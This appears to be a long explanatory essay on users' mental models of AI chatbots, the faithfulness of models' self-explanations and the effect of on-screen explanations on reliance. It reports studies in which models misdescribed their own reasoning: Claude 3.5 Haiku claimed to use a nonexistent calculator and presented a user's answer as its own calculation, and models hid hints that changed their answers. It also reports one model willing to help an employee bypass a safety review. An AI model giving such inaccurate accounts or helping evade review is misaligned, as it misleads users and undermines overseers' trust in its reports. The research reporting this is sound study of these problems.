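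O'Brien and colleagues then examined 500 conversations about Python programming from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot in these conversations could not search the web, open files, run code or remember earlier sessions. A user who gave it a web address and asked about the page probably thought it could read the page. The conversations contained signs of several mistaken beliefs, including ones about web access, running code and access to the user's computer. These signs are not conclusive, because some users may have been testing how the chatbot would respond.

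Many of these beliefs were wrong only about that chatbot at that time. In 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python code, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. Whether someone was right to expect ChatGPT to run code therefore depended on the month and their subscription. Chatbots with very different abilities can also have nearly identical chat windows.

Drivers of semi-autonomous cars get clearer feedback, because they can compare what the car does with what they would have done. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 such drivers, 12 of whom drove Teslas. Many of their theories were about what the car could "see". One driver thought too many vehicles and pedestrians overwhelmed the system, while another thought it had too little input to keep going on empty roads in North Dakota and Montana. A third concluded that his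 car had tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road on the other side. A fourth had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes.

The drivers used these theories to decide when to trust the car. One avoided autopilot in places crowded with tourists. If his theory is wrong, he only does more of the driving himself. Concluding from one encounter with a deer that the car avoids animals would be much more dangerous. We cannot tell from the interviews how well the theories predicted the cars' behaviour, and Perry and Ammari found that the drivers lacked the information to check their theories.

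### Giving people a different mental model

People who hold different beliefs about AI also differ in other ways, so interviews can't show whether the beliefs change how people act. Two experiments from 2026 dealt with this by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same technology.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools suited to certain tasks, and the third presented them as potential companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. The average rating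 was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 among everyone else. The companion video raised the ratings for thinking and emotions, but everyone gave very low ratings for bodily capacities.

The machine and tool videos had no such effect on these beliefs, but they made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. On the same scale, confidence averaged 5.15 after the machine video and 5.39 after the tool video, compared with 4.70 with no video. This is another case of people feeling more in control, but the experiment did not test whether they could get better results.

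Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample and also tested how much people relied on a model's answers. The 604 participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each question, they read a reply to it from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. For example, one reply said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving in the area.

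The companion video again changed people's beliefs, but none of the videos had an overall effect on reliance. On average, people gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups ranged from 74% to 77%. People were no more likely to agree with Theta when it was right, agreeing with 71% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). They did react to contradictions, agreeing with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the inconsistent ones.

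Among people who had watched the machine video, the drop was significantly larger, from 87% to 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. However, half of the self-contradictory replies gave the right answer, so rejecting more of them does not necessarily mean relying on Theta appropriately.

The machine video explained how language models work, but the comparison groups heard a different message altogether. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, isolated the effect of such an explanation more directly. They distinguish a *functional* mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a *structural* one, which also covers how the system works. (Creel used the same two words for different kinds of transparency.)

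Researchers asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a job application letter in up to 20 minutes, using an assistant based on a version of GPT-3.5. When the writer pressed Tab, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers made it put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions. Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how a language model generated the suggestions and how the software filtered them.

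The researchers expected the longer video to make people more careful, and a pilot with eight people had suggested it would: 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked contained mistakes, compared with 22% in the other group. In the main experiment, however, people who had watched the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, even though they did better on questions about how the assistant worked. Their finished letters also contained more errors, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, according to the grammar checker Grammarly.

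Most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference. The groups were similar in how often they asked for suggestions, what share they accepted, how much they edited them and how many instructions they gave. The researchers rated the two groups' letters about equally for relevance, clarity and tone. The longer video seemed to make the assistant easier to use, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both groups felt equally in control, and they attributed their sense of control to what the interface let them do, such as asking for suggestions only when they wanted them and rejecting the ones they disliked.

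Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. The nine-minute video may also have been more tiring than the four-minute one. Native English speakers made up 42% of the group that watched the longer video and 67% of the other group, although a further analysis found no sign that this explained the result on faulty suggestions. With only 24 people in each group and a pilot that pointed the other way, the experiment is weak evidence that structural knowledge does harm, but better evidence against a large benefit, at least for this kind of task.

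One reason may be that the knowledge had little to do with the task. Knowing that a model produces likely continuations of a text doesn't help people spot a misspelt word. Someone who hears that the software filters the suggestions might assume that it filters out the mistakes. Structural knowledge should help more if it tells people when to step in. Rismani and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding its unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it.

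### From one answer to the next

Most people judge chatbots without knowing much about how they work. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Between 63% and 70% trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information at least somewhat on health, legal matters, elections, public services and climate change. But people who trust chatbots in general still don't know which questions a chatbot will get right, and have to guess from the answers they have already seen.

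Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the *human generalization function*. Take a model *f* and a question *x*. A person starts with a belief *b*(*x* | *f*), the probability they give to the model answering *x* correctly. They then see how the model answers another question, *x′*, and their belief becomes *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*). The change in belief is

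*Δ* = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

Suppose someone thinks a model has a 60% chance of answering a question about metabolism correctly. If they lower their estimate to 40% after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong, the change is −0.2. If they instead see it answer a question about a television sitcom, their estimate will probably stay at 60%, and the change is zero.

People then use the model for the questions they think it can answer. Let *h*(*x* | *f*) be the share of their questions that are *x*, and let *t*(*x*) be 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model's accuracy in use is the sum of *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*) over all questions. An ordinary benchmark keeps the mix of questions fixed, so a model that gets more of them right always scores higher. In use, the mix depends on what people believe about the model, so a model that can answer more questions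 correctly may still have lower accuracy.

One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how. A user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus, and multivariable calculus, which students normally learn last. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The user tests each model on one multivariable question, then uses it for any question they think it has at least a 90% chance of getting right.

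| Kind of question | Model A | User's belief in A after the test | Model B | User's belief in B after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | 95% | Right | 99% |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | 20% | Wrong | 95% |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | 5% | Right | 97% |

Model A fails the test, so the user gives it only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. Model B passes. The user assumes that any model that can do the harder calculus can also do the easier kind, and gives it all 300 questions. Model B gets 200 right, an accuracy of 67%, even though it can answer every question that model A can.

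Whether the user is worse off with model B depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Model B gives 100 more right answers than model A, but also 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the user is equally well off with either model. Requiring 90% confidence makes sense when a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. In that case, if each right answer earns one point, the user gains 100 points with model A and loses 700 with model B.

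Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models if one is at least as good as the other on every question and neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof doesn't show that this happens in practice, so they also ran an online survey. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

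For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when they would. It predicted that a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

They then used BERT as a stand-in for human users and compared its estimates with the actual answers of eight models. When a mistake mattered as much as a missed opportunity, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.57 out of 1, against 0.47 for Alpaca, the weakest model. When the user required 99% confidence, wrong answers carried nearly all the weight. GPT-4 then came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392, because people were slightly more overconfident about the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

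This second gap is very small, and it depends on BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer, while real users see many. All eight models are also old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change as they got to know language models better. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, so people have fewer chances to be overconfident in them.

The mistakes that remain can be hard to predict. In the 2024 study, Meta's Llama 2 correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football team, then failed a problem with almost the same wording. Kelly and colleagues found similar lapses in the best models they tested in November 2026.

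People also judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers and colleagues studied this in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) by comparing users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to them. The difference is the *calibration gap*. If a model gives its answers a 70% chance of being right but users think 90% are right, the gap is 20 percentage points. The paper also measures a *discrimination gap*, the difference between how well the model's confidence and the users' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

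Users tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when the models explained their answers in their usual style. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Users judged the models' accuracy better when the explanations reflected how confident the model was. They had misjudged it partly because the usual explanations left out this information, which the models could provide.

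### When a wrong theory is good enough

Even the developers of language models have no complete and correct theory that could replace users' folk theories. Instead of trying to correct a folk theory, a user might do better to look for a rule that predicts well in the situations they actually meet.

Suppose the man with the swollen knee believes that the chatbot looks up its answers in a medical database. If the chatbot answers only from its training, he is wrong, but his belief may still lead him to expect good answers about common complaints, and he will often get them. The belief misleads him when his complaint is rare, which is when the chatbot is least reliable. A database with no entry for the complaint would return nothing, but a language model may produce a fluent wrong answer, and he would trust it because he thinks it came from the database.

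A false theory can also do harm when the rule based on it works. Eslami and colleagues mention Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought the women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures were actually prominent because they were popular with other users. Blocking the mothers presumably reduced the number of baby pictures these users saw, but it also cut them off from their friends for something Facebook's software had done.

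People can safely use rough theories for things they do often and can check, because they soon discover their mistakes, but they need accurate information when failures are rare or hidden. A driver who wrongly expects the car to carry on over the crest of a hill finds out within seconds, while someone who wrongly thinks a friend has stopped posting might not find out for years.

That information does not have to explain how the system works inside. FeedVis showed people which posts they were missing without explaining how Facebook's algorithm ranked posts, and many changed how they used the site. The longer video about the writing assistant explained the mechanism, but its viewers did not catch more mistakes. A line above the WildChat text box saying that the chatbot could not open links or run code would probably have helped users more than a lesson on neural networks.

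## Can a language model tell its user why it gave an answer?

A user who wants to know why a chatbot gave a particular answer can ask it. Suppose the chatbot tells the man with the swollen knee to see a doctor today, and when he asks why, it replies that a knee that is hot as well as swollen may be infected. That may be medically correct, but it doesn't show that the heat led to the advice. The chatbot might have given the same advice to anyone with a swollen knee, perhaps because its system prompt includes an instruction to do so whenever someone mentions a symptom.

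An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the output. A language model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the answer, one token after another. It learned from many texts in which people give reasons, so it can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer without using any record of the earlier computation. But it can also draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, so a faithful explanation is possible, though only experiments can show how often models give one.

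### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the activations of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it added 36 and 59. They identified patterns, which they call features, that respond to things a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. Then they traced which features strengthened which others.

They found two parallel lines of calculation. One used only approximate values. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 fed into a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

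When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The arithmetic is correct, but the researchers had found a different method inside the model.

The same last-digit feature was active when the model predicted a year in a list of academic references. The reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995, and 1995 is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature helps to produce the last digit, although the researchers warn that their method shows only part of what a model computes.

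They think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but it learned to add through a separate process that gave it no description of its method. Nothing in training forced the explanation to match the method. The schoolbook reply justifies the answer without describing how the model reached it. It is still useful to someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right, because they can check it on paper.

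Reasoning traces, like explanations the model gives afterwards, can misreport how it reached an answer. The same researchers found one faithful example and two unfaithful ones. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator and seems to have guessed. In the third case, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model divided the user's answer by 5 and wrote down the result, 0.8, as the cosine. To a reader, the written steps would have looked like an ordinary calculation that confirmed the user's answer.

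### Planting a hint

Most testers can't look inside a model, but they can test its explanations by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The tester asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is A, and this time the model answers A. Only the hint has changed, so it probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the professor. An unfaithful one might give only chemical reasons for choosing A.

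Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that such hints regularly changed models' answers without appearing in the models' written reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the test on models that produce reasoning traces, using six kinds of hint. The table gives their results as Young reports them. Young then tried the same six kinds on 12 models with published weights.

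*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on what users can see in the final answer. The prompt included an answer suggested by the user and an instruction to end with a line naming any supplied information the model had relied on, or "none".

| Models | Text examined | Share of influenced answers that mentioned the hint | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning trace | 25% | Chen, Benton and colleagues |
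| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning trace | 39% | Chen, Benton and colleagues |
| 12 open-weight models | Reasoning trace | 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model | Young |
| Nine leading models | Final answer | 1% to 31%, depending on the model | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Final answer | 55% | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-5 mini | Final answer | 71% | Zhou and colleagues |

Rates vary so widely among the open-weight models that a single rate for "AI" would be misleading. The rate also depends on the hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The method of marking matters too, because someone has to decide whether a passing reference to the professor counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of marking the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A long trace isn't evidence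 of faithfulness, since Chen, Benton and colleagues found that the unfaithful traces tended to be longer.

Users who see only the final answer miss some of the information in the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4% of cases, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not. The reverse was true in only 0.5%. These figures come from a keyword search, so some traces may have mentioned the hint without identifying it as a reason for the answer.

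A model could score 100% on the basic test by mentioning the suggestion every time, so Zhou and colleagues also counted how often models credited a suggestion that had made no difference. They asked each question four more times without the suggestion. If a model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four repeats, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it gave that answer in at least three repeats, they counted the suggestion as making no difference.

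By this measure, GPT-5 mini credited the user's suggestion in 71% of the cases where it mattered and 65% of the cases where it didn't, so its statement gave almost no information about whether the suggestion mattered. GPT-5.5 did better, with 55% and 23%. It was therefore right in 55% of the first group and 77% of the second, which averages to 66%. This was the best score of the eleven models, and random guessing would score 50%.

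The distinction matters to anyone who offers a chatbot their own theory. Suppose the man writes that he thinks he has gout, and the chatbot agrees. He has something like a second opinion if it would have said gout anyway, but if it said gout only because he did, it has just repeated his guess. He could not have learned which was true from the statements of most of these models.

Planted hints are artificial, and they test cases where the model can reach its answer without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. It also cites evidence that a model can settle on its answer early and then go on producing reasoning that no longer affects the answer.

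### Changing the activations and asking about them

The hint test shows that many explanations are unfaithful, but it doesn't show whether a model can ever report on its own workings. A researcher can test that by changing something inside the model and seeing whether its report changes too, as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

Lindsey calls a model's report introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and does so by an internal route rather than through the model reading its own earlier text. An experiment described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) shows why he needed the last condition. Researchers asked a model to report its temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. When they had told it to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported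 a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. A second model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

In his main experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. He added these numbers to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and then identify the word correctly.

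Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though by the rule of three its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3%. Explaining the set-up to the model helped a good deal. When Lindsey instead asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection.

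Another of his experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. He forced the model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. When he also added the numbers for bread to its activations before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had thought of bread.

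Later work has supported part of this result and narrowed it. In a summary of a 2026 follow-up on models with published weights, Macar reports modest detection rates and no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify what. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete things. A user who asks "why" needs to know what the disturbance was, so a model that can only detect one would not help much.

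*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that eight smaller models, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, were essentially no better than guessing at detecting changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation while it worked on an ordinary test question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. In matched "sham" runs, he asked the same thing but altered nothing. He measured the chance that an altered run would get a higher detection score than a sham run, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007.

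The information was present in the models' activations. A simple program that read them could tell altered runs from sham runs 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in another. After fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), one model classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly, including kinds of alteration absent from its training. Another model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was usually lower when Ferrara had altered something. He concludes that the models fail at the step of putting their internal state into words.

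In an experiment on a larger model, the result depended heavily on the set-up. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model with 32 billion parameters nine numbered sentences and strongly disturbed its activations on one of them. When asked which sentence had been altered, the model was right 89.6% of the time if the disturbance was applied at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time if it was applied a few layers later. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

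Even the higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because the disturbance was easy to detect. A simple classifier could find the right sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained version of the network. Rubin and colleagues argue that a model could pass this test without any general ability to inspect its own computation. The test also concerns an artificial disturbance, whereas the man wants to know about the ordinary computation that led to his advice.

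### Training a model to explain itself

If a model has information about how it reached an answer but leaves it out of its explanation, training might teach it to include it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of correct descriptions of what happened inside them. The researchers got these descriptions by running experiments on the original model. In one, they had it complete "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. In another, they removed hints from multiple-choice questions and recorded the effect on the answer.

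They then tested the trained models on new cases. As a comparison, they trained a different model to describe the first one.

| What the model had to describe | Model trained to describe itself | Different model with the same training | Model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of input activates a feature (score out of 100) | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| The effect of replacing some activations | 64% right | 54% right | 5% right |
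| The effect of removing a hint | 83% right | 58% right | 9% right |

Training made a large difference, and models usually described themselves better than another model could. But this advantage may come partly from resemblance. In the first task, a close relative of the model being described did just as well as the model itself, while a much larger but less similar one did no better. The untrained scores are the relevant ones for someone using an ordinary chatbot, unless its developer has added this kind of training.

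Zhou and colleagues used a similar method to teach models to state what they had relied on. They kept each model's reasoning and answer but corrected its final line to reflect whether removing the information would have changed the answer. One model's average score rose from 49% to 86%, higher than any of the eleven leading models, though it still got about one response in six wrong. When they put the acknowledgement in the reasoning instead, the model learned to include it there, but its final line remained no more accurate than chance.

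A model trained to explain itself might only have memorised facts about how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check. Training a model to explain itself also shifts its behaviour slightly, so the explanations it learns from gradually go out of date. Suppose the original model switched its answer from B to A when it saw a hint, and the training examples describe this switch, but the trained model answers B with or without the hint. If it had only memorised the examples, it would still describe the switch.

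Guo and colleagues found that, when the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. The effect appeared only if the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. When they changed activations at many points in the network, changes that affected the answer tended to affect the explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89). This suggests that the model had learned to use some of the same computation for both.

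Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, asked whether such a shared cause could reveal which self-reports are genuine. They invented characters with hidden preferences, such as how much weight Gregor Samsa gives to a washing machine's noise, price and other qualities. They trained a model to choose for each character, but never to describe the preferences. A third of the way through training, the model chose well, but the preferences it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices revealed. By the end, the correlation was 0.83.

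They then trained 64 models that all chose well, 32 of which reported their preferences accurately and 32 of which didn't. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the added training contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, and compared the two sets of estimates. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. The method can distinguish the two groups, but their scores overlap, so it can't show which group a single model belongs to.

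Some of the accurate models had low similarity, so they may have been right without consulting the preferences they used. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this problem *causal bypass*. A report that bypasses the state it describes may be wrong as soon as that state changes, even if it was accurate before.

### Testing a stated reason

All these experiments checked the model's words against either its activations or its behaviour when the input changed. Outsiders who can't see the activations can still check the behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this check. Their program finds odd behaviour in a model's responses, changes one thing in the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

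In one case, Google's model Gemma misread a short piece of code containing a function that picks a random number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The programmer had named the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When the investigating program renamed them "a" and "b", which didn't change what the code did, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. A user who asked Gemma why it made the mistake would have had no way to tell whether its reply was the real reason.

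A full investigation tries five to 15 such changes, which requires at least 150 responses, and costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues still trust the measured effects more than the explanations built on them, and they expect many of those explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete.

The man could do a small version of this test by hand. He could describe his knee in 30 new conversations, leave out the heat in another 30, and count how often the chatbot tells him to see a doctor today in each set. If the count fell from 27 to 5, he would know that mentioning the heat made a difference. If it fell only to 26, the heat probably wasn't needed, but it might still have played a part, since the swelling alone could be enough to produce the same advice. Neither result would show whether the thought of an infection influenced the advice.

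A user also can't remove any part of the prompt that he can't see. Karvonen and colleagues found one model willing to help an employee get around a safety review, and traced this willingness to a line in the system prompt that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

Asking for more reasons in the same conversation only produces more text of the same kind. The man would do better to treat the reply as a medical claim than as a report about the chatbot. He can look up whether a hot, swollen knee needs a doctor today, or ask a pharmacist, and the answer doesn't depend on what happened inside the model.

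## Do explanations on the screen help people judge an answer?

Even an unfaithful explanation can give the man with the swollen knee a medical claim to look up, but it may also be so convincing that he doesn't bother.

People who put explanations on a screen may have any of three aims, and researchers measure success differently for each:

- *Persuading* people to accept the answer. Researchers count how often people accept it.
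- *Conveying how the system works*. Researchers ask people to predict what the system will do in new cases.
- *Helping people tell right answers from wrong ones*. Researchers compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones.

An explanation that raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike from 60% to 80% is persuasive, but it doesn't help people tell them apart. Researchers usually call the goal *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

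| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this definition depends on luck. Suppose a bank receives two identical loan applications, and its model predicts that both applicants will repay. The bank lends to both, and one defaults. According to the table, the bank relied on the model appropriately in one case and too much in the other, though it couldn't have told the applications apart when it made the loans. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people follow the system when it is more likely than they are to be right. This is a fairer way to judge one person's decision. The table still works for comparing explanations, because experimenters know the right answers and can average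 over many decisions.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would improve their results. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

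Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who got the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer.

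The explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer made people about five percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for people to see.

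### Five ways to present an exam answer

Chatbots can explain their answers in fluent prose, and some also show a reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such text affects people who cannot easily check the answer. The model DeepSeek R1 answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but would have struggled to solve the problems.

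Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by another model;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which a different model wrote after being told to explain why the answer was correct;
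- the answer with arguments for and against it.

The table shows accuracy, meaning how often people judged answers correctly, and the share of right answers they accepted. Together, these figures determine the share of wrong answers they accepted. Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. With the full trace, accuracy was 60.4% and people accepted 76.0% of the right answers, so they rejected 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8% of the wrong ones and accepted about 55%.

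| Display | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning summary | 56.2% | 65% | 52% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The trace did not help people catch wrong answers, and they still accepted more than half of them. But compared with the answer alone, it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about two. (The paper's directly reported figures for wrong answers differ slightly, with 54% accepted in both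 cases.) People who saw the trace accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, the same gap as for people who saw both sides. The gap was eight points for people who saw only the answer.

People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw the trace than when they saw arguments for and against, which made them more sceptical. The trace therefore suits someone who loses more by rejecting a right answer than by accepting a wrong one, and the arguments suit someone in the opposite position.

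The trace may have helped because some traces were visibly bad, and a confusing one seems to have warned participants that the answer might be wrong. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they said the trace had helped, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and their judgement was correct 56% of the time. When they said it hadn't, they accepted only 36% of the answers and were correct 67% of the time, because most of those answers were wrong.

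The two-sided explanation may have helped mainly by reminding people that the answer could be wrong. It did not always identify real mistakes. For one calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the answer listed possible errors, such as getting the sign of an integral wrong, without showing that R1 had made any of them.

All of these differences are uncertain because each display produced only about 200 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, an accuracy difference of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance, and the largest difference from showing the answer alone was 6.6 points. On the same assumption, the 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But each person made eight judgements, and everyone saw four of the same problems, so the true margins of error are probably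 wider. The best accuracy was only about ten points better than tossing a coin.

### Feeling that one understands

People rated the one-sided explanation highest for helping them understand how R1 had reached its answer. They said it had helped in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the trace. Yet the model that wrote the explanation had seen only the problem and the answer, so it could not have known how R1 got there.

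Psychologists have studied similar mistakes about everyday objects. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Rozenblit and Keil on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it in detail. Chromik and colleagues tested for a similar illusion with AI. After seeing a system's explanations, people felt they understood its behaviour but did badly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. The explanations had failed at the second aim described above, though the users thought the explanations had succeeded.

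People's ratings are also a poor guide to the third aim. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate text that accompanied answers to five questions about when events happened. Each person saw one of four kinds of text and rated how easily they could follow each step on a five-point scale. R1's raw traces scored 3.46, explanations of the traces 4.28 and summaries 4.54. Short traces that a conventional program had built from the relevant facts scored highest, at 4.84. People also found the raw traces much more demanding and frustrating than the summaries.

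Nobody in that study had to decide whether an answer was right. In the exam experiment, people did slightly better with the raw trace than with the summary, though the difference could be chance. A summary is easier to read partly because it leaves out hesitations and false starts, which may warn a reader that something is wrong.
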